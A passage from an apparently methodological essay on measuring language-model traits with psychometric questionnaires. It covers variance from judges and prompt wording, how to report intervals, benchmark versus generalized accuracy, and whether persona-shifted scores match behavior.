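The extra items give a better estimate of the score under that one instruction, 3.8, but they don't move the interval toward 3.5. The small study's error bar therefore reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

In the Chatbot Arena data, coverage of the usual 95 percent interval also fell, reaching 78 percent at 2,000 matches. Coverage of Messing's corrected interval, which adds the estimated variance from judges, prompts and their interactions, stayed at or above 95 percent.

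Wording was probably a small part of the problem. The choice of judge accounts for 8.8 percent of the variance in single ratings, the prompt for 1.2 percent, and the interaction between them for 0.7 percent. More matches can't reduce these three components, and the judge makes up more than four fifths of their total. The result is good evidence about what happens when a test holds an important source of variation constant, but a questionnaire without a judge could lose more or less coverage.

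### Finding the largest source of error

A safety benchmark gives a stronger warning against assuming that prompts matter most. Messing took 141 responses from four models to requests in 12 hazard categories, and had three language models judge whether each response was safe. The design crossed the judges with five prompts, three temperatures and eight runs. These are the main sources of variance in the overall share of safe responses:

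| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording alone | Less than 0.5% |

The three terms that involve the judge add up to about 73 percent of the variance. Leaving out any one judge changed that total to between 68 and 83 percent, so a single unusual judge doesn't explain it. A tester who used the whole budget on twenty paraphrases for one judge would have left most of this variance in place.

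The judge's share is only 0.8 percent in single verdicts, because averaging has not yet reduced the other kinds of noise. The noise in individual answers is therefore a poor guide to what to add.

Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each lowered the projected standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost. Keeping three judges but using all five prompts and eight runs would lower it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the original cost.

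The best plan was different for the multiple-choice test MMLU, which needs no judge. The questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, and the four interchangeable prompts for very little. Messing's method therefore added questions first, and added prompts only when all 200 questions were in use. At larger budgets, this gave about half the error of using a single prompt.

Such a small component can make that much difference because the test includes every available question, so the choice of questions adds no error to the score on those 200. The remaining error comes mostly from prompts and runs, and the one-prompt plan could not reduce the part due to prompts.

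A personality questionnaire scored by reading a digit is closer to MMLU in this respect, while one where a language model grades free-text answers is closer to the safety benchmark. In either case, the tester can conclude that a factor is unimportant only if the pilot varied it. The variances show only how much judges disagree, so the tester needs human labels or items with known answers to find out which judge is right.

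### A fixed test and the questions beyond it

The MMLU result depended on treating the 200 questions as the whole test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy a tester might claim. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the work in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

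Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 percent, with no uncertainty for that model and prompt. Its generalized accuracy is also estimated at 80 percent, but a different set of 100 questions could be easier or harder, so the 95 percent interval is about ±8 percentage points.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's own summary, *New Report*, explains that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. The common method of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy. That interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty about questions outside the benchmark.

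They recommend generalized linear mixed models, a version of the mixed model that also suits right-or-wrong answers. These mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions. They can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a set of AI models averaged roughly 83 percent on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Their results on the table task were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions. Repeated runs would therefore help more on the fallacies task than on the table task.

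NIST AI 800-3 concerns the choice of questions, but the same distinction applies to prompts. A score for one exact prompt is a legitimate result with a narrow interval, and it is enough for a company that will only ever use that prompt. Estimating a score that applies to any reasonable wording requires testing several wordings, and the interval is usually wider.

### What to report

Messing looked at ten benchmarks and three annotation studies, and found that none of the benchmarks separated the variance due to prompts. A reader who wants to know how much a published score depends on wording usually can't find out. A psychometric test of a language model should report at least the following:

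- **Every prompt:** the exact text of each one, with its score, along with the model version, temperature, scoring method and number of runs.
- **The mean and spread over paraphrases:** the standard deviation of the paraphrase scores as well as the interval, because the interval shrinks as the number of paraphrases grows and the standard deviation does not.
- **Each persona condition separately:** including the condition with no persona.
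- **The set of prompts the interval covers:** who or what wrote them, from what starting text, and what they all have in common.

Reporting every prompt protects against selective reporting of favorable results. With the invented variances, one model's scores under different paraphrases have a standard deviation of 0.32. A tester who tried ten paraphrases and published only the highest score would overstate the average by about 0.49 points, nearly as much as the tour guide persona added. Messing cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues, who found that deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68 percent of statistically significant effects in studies that use language models to label data.

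For the chatbot tested with five paraphrases, with and without the tour guide persona, the main results would be:

| Condition | Mean | Standard deviation over paraphrases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.30 | 0.21 | 3.04 to 3.56 |
| Tour guide | 3.80 | 0.22 | 3.52 to 4.08 |
| Difference on the same paraphrase | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.41 to 0.59 |

These intervals use a multiplier of 2.78, from the t distribution, because the tester has estimated the spread from only five paraphrases. With three, the multiplier is 4.30. The usual 1.96 would give intervals that contain the true value about 88 percent of the time with five paraphrases and 81 percent with three, even if the scores were normally distributed.

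The last row is necessary because a reader can't work it out from the first two. The intervals in those two rows overlap slightly, which might suggest that the persona had no clear effect.

Combining the two conditions into a single score of 3.55 with a wider error bar would be a mistake, because that score describes neither condition. Readers could also take the error bar to mean that the tester doesn't know the value and that more data would narrow the range. The tester already knows both values fairly well, and more data would only confirm that they differ.

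The width of such an error bar, like the pooled score, would depend on which personas the tester included. Adding a hermit persona with a score of 2.30 would raise the standard deviation of the condition means from 0.25 to 0.62. Messing likewise points out that the calculated sensitivity to temperature depends entirely on the levels the researcher chose.

Messing classifies judges as a fixed factor and recommends reporting the sensitivity to fixed choices alongside the score. But the corrected interval also adds the spread between judges, which allows for judges outside the panel. In simulations where the claim covered only the stated panel, this interval contained the true value 99 to 100 percent of the time, so it was wider than necessary. The interval suits a claim about any judge someone might use in future. For a claim about three named judges, a table with one row per judge is more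 informative, and the same applies to personas, system prompts and the two directions of a rating scale.

When a test compares several models, the table needs a row for every combination of model and condition. Each interval should come with a note on which prompts it covers, such as "instructions that a language model paraphrased from one template, in English, with an empty conversation history". Otherwise, readers may assume that the interval covers their own prompts, which the tester never sampled.

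## Testing whether a shifted score still reflects the construct

With enough paraphrases, a tester can establish that a chatbot scores 3.80 on extraversion as a tour guide and 3.30 with no persona. Neither score shows that the chatbot is extraverted beyond its answers to the questionnaire. Evidence for that has to come from its behavior in other tasks and its answers to other scales, and most of that evidence is correlational. Scatter and shifts in scores distort correlations in different ways.

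### What each error does to a correlation

If the random errors in two measures are unrelated, they weaken the correlation between them by an amount that Charles Spearman worked out in 1904:

$$r_{xy} = \rho\,\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the true scores, r_xx and r_yy are the two reliabilities, and r_xy is the observed correlation. Suppose the true correlation between models' extraversion and the number of follow-up questions they ask is 0.50. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.59 with one paraphrase, as in the earlier example, and the follow-up count has a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlation is 0.50 × √(0.59 × 0.80), or 0.34. Using five paraphrases raises the questionnaire's reliability to 0.88 and the observed correlation to 0.42.

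The tester can also reverse the formula and divide 0.34 by √(0.59 × 0.80) to recover 0.50. This works only if the reliability coefficient accounts for the errors that occurred. A tester who replaced 0.59 with a retest coefficient of 1, measured at temperature zero, would get only 0.38.

A constant shift changes neither correlations nor reliability, but it causes problems when the tester compares a score with a fixed number. Suppose people average 3.2 on the scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8 and a roughly normal distribution. The default score of 3.30 would put the chatbot at about the 55th percentile of people, and the tour guide's 3.80 at about the 77th. A company that rejects chatbots scoring above 3.5 would accept the default and reject the tour guide.

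A shift that varies between models does weaken correlations. In the earlier example, default scores had a variance of 0.10, and the models' different reactions to the persona added another 0.09. If those reactions are unrelated to default behavior, a true correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.50 × √(0.10/0.19), or 0.36, before accounting for random scatter. Spearman's correction can't reverse this drop, because the reactions count as real differences between models in the reliability coefficient.

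### Correlations that come from the personas

Personas can also create a correlation where the models have none. Suppose four models take tests of extraversion and risk-taking and score 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, and 4 and 4, so the correlation is zero. The tester then gives both tests under a recluse persona, which lowers every score by a point, and a party host persona, which raises every score by a point. The correlation is now 0.80 across the eight combinations of model and persona, but still zero within either persona.

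Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, showed how much structure a model can produce this way. They put one person's 20 answers to a Big Five questionnaire in the prompt and asked the model to answer nine other questionnaires as that person, on subjects such as stress, anxiety and resilience. They did this for 816 Chinese participants who had answered all ten. The correlations between scales in the simulated answers closely followed the human ones (R² above 0.88) but were stronger, as in Hsu and colleagues' simulation of Taiwanese students. For Gemini 2.5, the slope of the simulated correlations against the human ones was 1.42. The slope was the same when the model answered each item in a separate prompt, so earlier answers in the conversation didn't produce the pattern.

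Liu and colleagues present this as evidence of psychological reasoning, and it may well be. But it is a problem for anyone who validates a questionnaire by treating personas as respondents, because a single model can reproduce most of the correlations that theory predicts for people, without any differences between models. Jung and colleagues similarly object that the results of Serapio-García and colleagues' validation may depend on the personas chosen.

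A correlation across personas within one model is evidence that the model has learned which traits go together in people. A tester who wants to compare models should therefore calculate the correlation across models separately for each persona.

### Whether behavior follows the score from model to model

The most direct check is whether models with higher scores also show more of the construct in their behavior. Jung and colleagues paired each of their three questionnaires with a task that people might give a chatbot. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in race, and the researchers measured the gap in social and economic advantages between the neighborhoods recommended to each group. For morality, the models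 gave advice on dilemmas, and the researchers used GPT-4o to classify whether the advice favored a given moral value.

Across 16 models, the correlations between questionnaire scores and task results were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters praising women for their warmth. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a letter does not.

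With 16 models, a true correlation of zero could easily show up as anything between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the weak correlations don't rule out a moderate link. The word count is also a rough measure of sexism. The published list of "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so letters about women contain more of these words because of grammar alone. The neighborhood task doesn't have this flaw, though, and its result also conflicted with the questionnaire.

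Another possible explanation is that questionnaires written for people cover the wrong things. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested this with 300 new items about habits that language models are known for, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and 100 of the items formed five scales with alphas of at least 0.93. The models also answered 20 ordinary user requests five times each. Three language models rated all 2,500 responses, and a panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300.

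The results for the five scales were as follows:

| Scale | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Corrected for unreliability | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The mismatch on guardedness is the most informative because raters agreed most about that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity is an apparent exception, but an uncertain one, because its uncorrected interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70 and self-reported verbosity correlated only 0.12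 with the number of words the models wrote.

The correction uses the questionnaire's consistency under one set of instructions, so it doesn't account for scatter from rewording those instructions. This probably matters little, because even if the questionnaire's reliability across wordings were only 0.59, the average correlation would rise from 0.09 to about 0.18 after correction, which is still not a strong link.

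In the same study, self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with language models' ratings of behavior but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons, so it needs replication. If the difference replicates, testers who rely on language models to rate behavior could find support for a questionnaire that human ratings would not provide.

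*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* measured behavior differently, using 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five written replies. Earlier work had linked the replies to values and traits by asking 681 people how closely each reply matched their own thinking. The researchers measured how probable each reply was under eight open models, then ranked the values and traits by the probability of the replies linked to them.

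A long and a short questionnaire on the same constructs ranked those constructs similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for the Big Five. The correlations between questionnaire scores and the probabilities models gave to replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. People's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with, so the low correlations don't simply mean that the two methods measure different things. But the probability a model gives to someone else's reply is only a proxy for what the model would write itself. The Big Five correlations also compare rankings of just five traits, and they ranged from −0.80 to 0.90 across models, so the averages are more useful than any one model's figure.

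Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory, a self-regulation questionnaire and tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some bring losses. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it defers to the user. About 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those matched the direction found in human studies, about what chance would produce.

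In a separate analysis of each model, only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, with 82 percent of links in the human direction. This is a weak test because scores within one model differ only between system prompts, temperatures and runs, and the analysis adjusted for prompt and temperature. The remaining variation is mostly noise between runs, and there is no reason to expect this noise to predict behavior in a separate run. Even a model with a perfectly stable trait could therefore have only about 50 percent of links in the human direction.

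### Whether a persona changes behavior as well as answers

None of these comparisons shows whether behavior also changes when a persona changes the questionnaire score. To find out, the tester has to give the same model the questionnaire and a behavioral task, each with and without the persona, and check whether both results change.

Han and colleagues tested whether personas change models' behavior as well as their questionnaire scores. They used an agreeable persona and a self-regulated one, each written in three styles from earlier research. The agreeable persona should have made models give way to users more often, and the self-regulated persona should have made them take fewer risks. The personas strongly affected questionnaire scores but hardly affected behavior, although one style of the agreeable persona showed a small but significant link with giving way.

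The study's regressions predict the persona from the score, so their coefficients don't measure how much the persona changed the score. For one style, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, meaning that each one-standard-deviation increase in the score multiplied the odds that the prompt contained the persona by about 50. The matching coefficient for giving way to the user was 0.03, which multiplied the odds by only 1.03.

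The choice of tasks also made failure more likely. Han and colleagues picked sycophancy and risk-taking because these had shown the most counterintuitive patterns in the comparison without personas. A task where behavior matched questionnaire scores more closely might also have responded better to a persona. The personas consisted of trait words, which make questionnaire items easy to answer but provide little guidance on how many cards to turn over in the risk-taking task.

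*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* tested eight demographic personas, including a man, a woman, a left-wing person and someone aged 80 or over, in seven models. It compared how each persona changed a model's value profile with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two patterns point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The average was 0.60 for the longer questionnaire, 0.47 for the shorter one and −0.03 for reply probabilities.

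The personas did change the reply probabilities, just not in the way the groups differ. The results for opposite personas suggest a possible reason:

| Persona | Longer questionnaire | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |

The study treats the opposite signs in the last column as incoherence, but they could also arise if both personas shift the model's scores in the same direction. If men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, a shared shift will match one group and contradict the other. Any persona might cause this shift, perhaps because it adds text to the prompt. Subtracting the female persona's profile from the male persona's would remove the shared shift, and could reveal a difference between the personas that is hidden when each is compared with no persona.

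### When a shifted score describes the role

Personas can affect behavior, despite the failures so far. Ji and colleagues measured a large drop in constraint-following, which occurred in all eight of their models. If a persona changes a trait score and the matching behavior together, the tester has good reason to treat the score as a measure of a trait of the model in that role.

Lin describes two studies that compared models' test scores with the text they wrote. Jiang and colleagues gave models personality profiles and had them complete a questionnaire and write stories. The questionnaire scores matched the profiles and also correlated, to varying degrees, with the traits human raters perceived in the stories. Ma and colleagues replaced self-description with an association test on 5,000 neutral words, and its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. The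 second study concerns the choice of test rather than the effect of a persona, but it gives reason to doubt that the gap between scores and behavior is inevitable.

If a persona prompt instructs a model to be cheerful, and the model is cheerful both on a questionnaire and in a story, the agreement supports a claim about how the model behaves in that role. This holds even if the model is only following instructions. The same result is weak evidence about the model without a persona, because the instructions could explain the agreement.

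The agreement is also more convincing if the persona prompt doesn't mention the behavior. The archivist's prompt mentions small talk, so a refusal to chat adds little evidence. If the archivist also writes shorter replies to technical questions and suggests fewer group activities to a user planning a weekend, the persona has changed more than small talk. The raters shouldn't know which responses came from the archivist, and the effect should hold across several wordings of the role.

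The tester also has to predict the direction of the effect in advance, because otherwise almost any result can count as support. Lin cites Zakazov and colleagues' simulations of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an authority tells participants to give someone electric shocks. Models with a highly agreeable persona refused much earlier than models with no persona. Lin treats this as the reverse of the expected relation. But agreeableness includes compassion as well as compliance, and a compassionate participant would stop early.

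### Related scales and unrelated scales

Scores on related scales should correlate, which psychologists call convergent evidence. Jung and colleagues found correlations in the directions theory predicts across 17 models. Sexism correlated 0.47 with racism, respect for authority correlated 0.43 with benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need protection), and concern for fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism. None of these is strong evidence alone, because with 17 models a correlation has to reach about ±0.48 to be significant at the usual level.

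These same questionnaires failed to predict behavior. A habit of rejecting offensive statements would lower both the sexism and racism scores and make them correlate, regardless of how the models behave when they write letters or recommend neighborhoods. Because two questionnaires with the same format share many sources of error, a correlation between them is weak evidence that either one measures its construct.

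Changing the item format is a harder test. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the models rated direct statements about themselves and also chose between four responses to a scenario. Both kinds of item targeted the same tendencies but ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. A persona that raises scores on the direct statements may therefore leave the scenario scores unchanged, so a tester should include both kinds of item.

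Discriminant evidence comes from scores on unrelated scales, which should change little. Some change is acceptable because most traits are somewhat correlated in people. If extraversion and conscientiousness correlate 0.20, people who are one standard deviation less extraverted are on average 0.20 standard deviations less conscientious. An archivist persona that lowers extraversion by one standard deviation and conscientiousness by 0.20 fits that pattern. If it lowers conscientiousness by 0.80, the persona has changed something else, perhaps how favorably the model generally describes itself.

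In Han and colleagues' experiment, the self-regulated persona had a larger coefficient for conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than for self-regulation itself (2.2 to 2.9). The two constructs overlap, so this isn't necessarily a failure. The coefficients for agreeableness and openness were negative, although these traits rose with self-regulation when the models had no persona. Han and colleagues conclude that the persona reduced both traits.

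The regression used all six trait scores at once, so it doesn't support that conclusion. A negative coefficient for agreeableness means that, among outputs with the same scores on the other five scales, the less agreeable ones were more likely to come from the persona. The average agreeableness score could still have risen. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the unadjusted change in each scale's average, in human standard deviations.

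### Whether items keep their relation to the construct

A scale score can move in the right direction for the wrong reason if the persona changes how items relate to the trait. To test for this, psychometricians write the answer to item *i* as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where ξ is the trait, α_i is the item's intercept, ε_i is noise, and the loading λ_i is the amount by which the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. Sühr and colleagues give William Meredith's 1993 definition of measurement invariance, which requires that

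$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\; g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every trait level y and group g, where F is the distribution of answers. In other words, once the trait level is known, the group makes no further difference to the answers. The groups can be humans and models, two models, or two prompts.

One weaker form, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings, so that a difference in the trait has the same effect on the answers in each group. To compare averages, the tester needs equal intercepts too, because a higher intercept raises answers without any change in the trait.

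Suppose "is talkative" has a loading of 0.8 and "is full of energy" has a loading of 0.6. If the archivist persona lowers extraversion by 1.5 units, the answers should fall by 1.2 and 0.9 points, or 1.05 on average. If the answer to "is talkative" instead falls by 2.1 points and the other doesn't change, the average drop is still 1.05, but a change in extraversion can't explain why only one answer changed. The model probably applied the prompt's mention of small talk only to the item about talkativeness.

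If the items have equal loadings and the persona lowers every answer by the same amount, this check can't distinguish the result from a change in the trait. Reverse-keyed items can reveal a general tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, but separating the trait from a tendency to give socially desirable answers usually requires behavioral evidence.

Sühr and colleagues compare how strongly the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loads on open-mindedness, the trait it is supposed to measure, in people and in a 2023 version of GPT-4. The loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 across a hundred runs of the whole 60-item inventory on GPT-4 at temperature 1. With standardized scores, the squared loading is the share of the item's variance that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36 percent of the variance in people and about 6 percent in GPT-4.

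The human figure describes differences between people, whereas the GPT-4 figure describes differences between runs of one model under one prompt. Asking one person the same questions a hundred times might not reproduce the Big Five either. Sühr and colleagues also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and report that invariance also failed when they used personas to create the variation. The example illustrates the method clearly, but one item from one old model can't show how large the problem is in general.

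The missing five-factor structure in Dorner and colleagues' 2023 experiment is the same kind of failure across a whole inventory. In people, items for the same trait, such as extraversion, correlate more with each other than with items for other traits, so a table of correlations shows five blocks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that the models' answers lacked these blocks in both that experiment and a later study by Wang and colleagues, although alpha was high.

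Alpha can be high even when items don't group by trait. If 12 extraversion items have an average correlation of 0.40 with each other, alpha is 0.89. Alpha is still 0.89 if they also correlate 0.40 with the items for the other four traits, but then the questionnaire doesn't distinguish extraversion from those traits.

The relation between items and constructs can also depend on how obvious the wording makes the construct. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* rewrote 84 items to make their constructs harder to recognize. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five Inventory, the share of variance in item scores explained by the traits fell from 49 to 24 percent, with a drop in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53 to 43 percent, which was not statistically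 significant.

Some of that drop may have occurred because rewriting changed what the items mean, since saying that you keep a conversation going after everyone else has run out of things to say is a stronger claim than saying that you are talkative. But the new items also agreed better with the reply probabilities on average, which would be surprising if rewriting had only made them worse. Much of the consistency on the original Big Five items therefore seems to come from models recognizing what the items have in common.

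Invariance can also fail between models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions can raise its average score considerably without making it more capable in general, so the same score can mean different things for two models.

A full invariance test of a 44-item questionnaire needs far more respondents than the dozen or so models in a typical study, and using personas as extra respondents brings back the problem of correlations that the personas create. With few models, a tester can at least use the persona-by-item interaction from the mixed model to compare each item's change with the change expected from its loading. If two or three items account for most of the shift, the tester should report those items separately.

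### Claims that each pattern of results permits

The rows assume that the tester has used several paraphrases and, where there is a persona, several wordings of it.

| Pattern of results | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The persona moves the questionnaire score but not the matching behavior | The model describes itself differently in this role |
| The persona moves the score and the behavior as predicted, and unrelated scales change little | The model shows more or less of the trait when it plays this role |
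| The persona moves the behavior in a direction the questionnaire didn't predict | The role changes the behavior, but the score is no guide to how |
| The persona moves most scales toward approved or disapproved answers | The role changes how favorably the model describes itself; no claim about a single trait |
| A few items account for most of the shift | The role changes the answers to those items; no claim about the whole scale |
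| Two scales correlate across personas but not across models within a persona | The model links the two traits when it plays characters |
| Related scales correlate across models with no persona, but behavior doesn't follow | Models that answer one questionnaire in a certain way tend to answer the other accordingly |
| Scores with no persona predict behavior across models | The score can rank these models on that behavior by default |
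| Items have the same loadings and intercepts in people and models, and behavior follows the score in both | The model's level of the trait can be compared with human norms |
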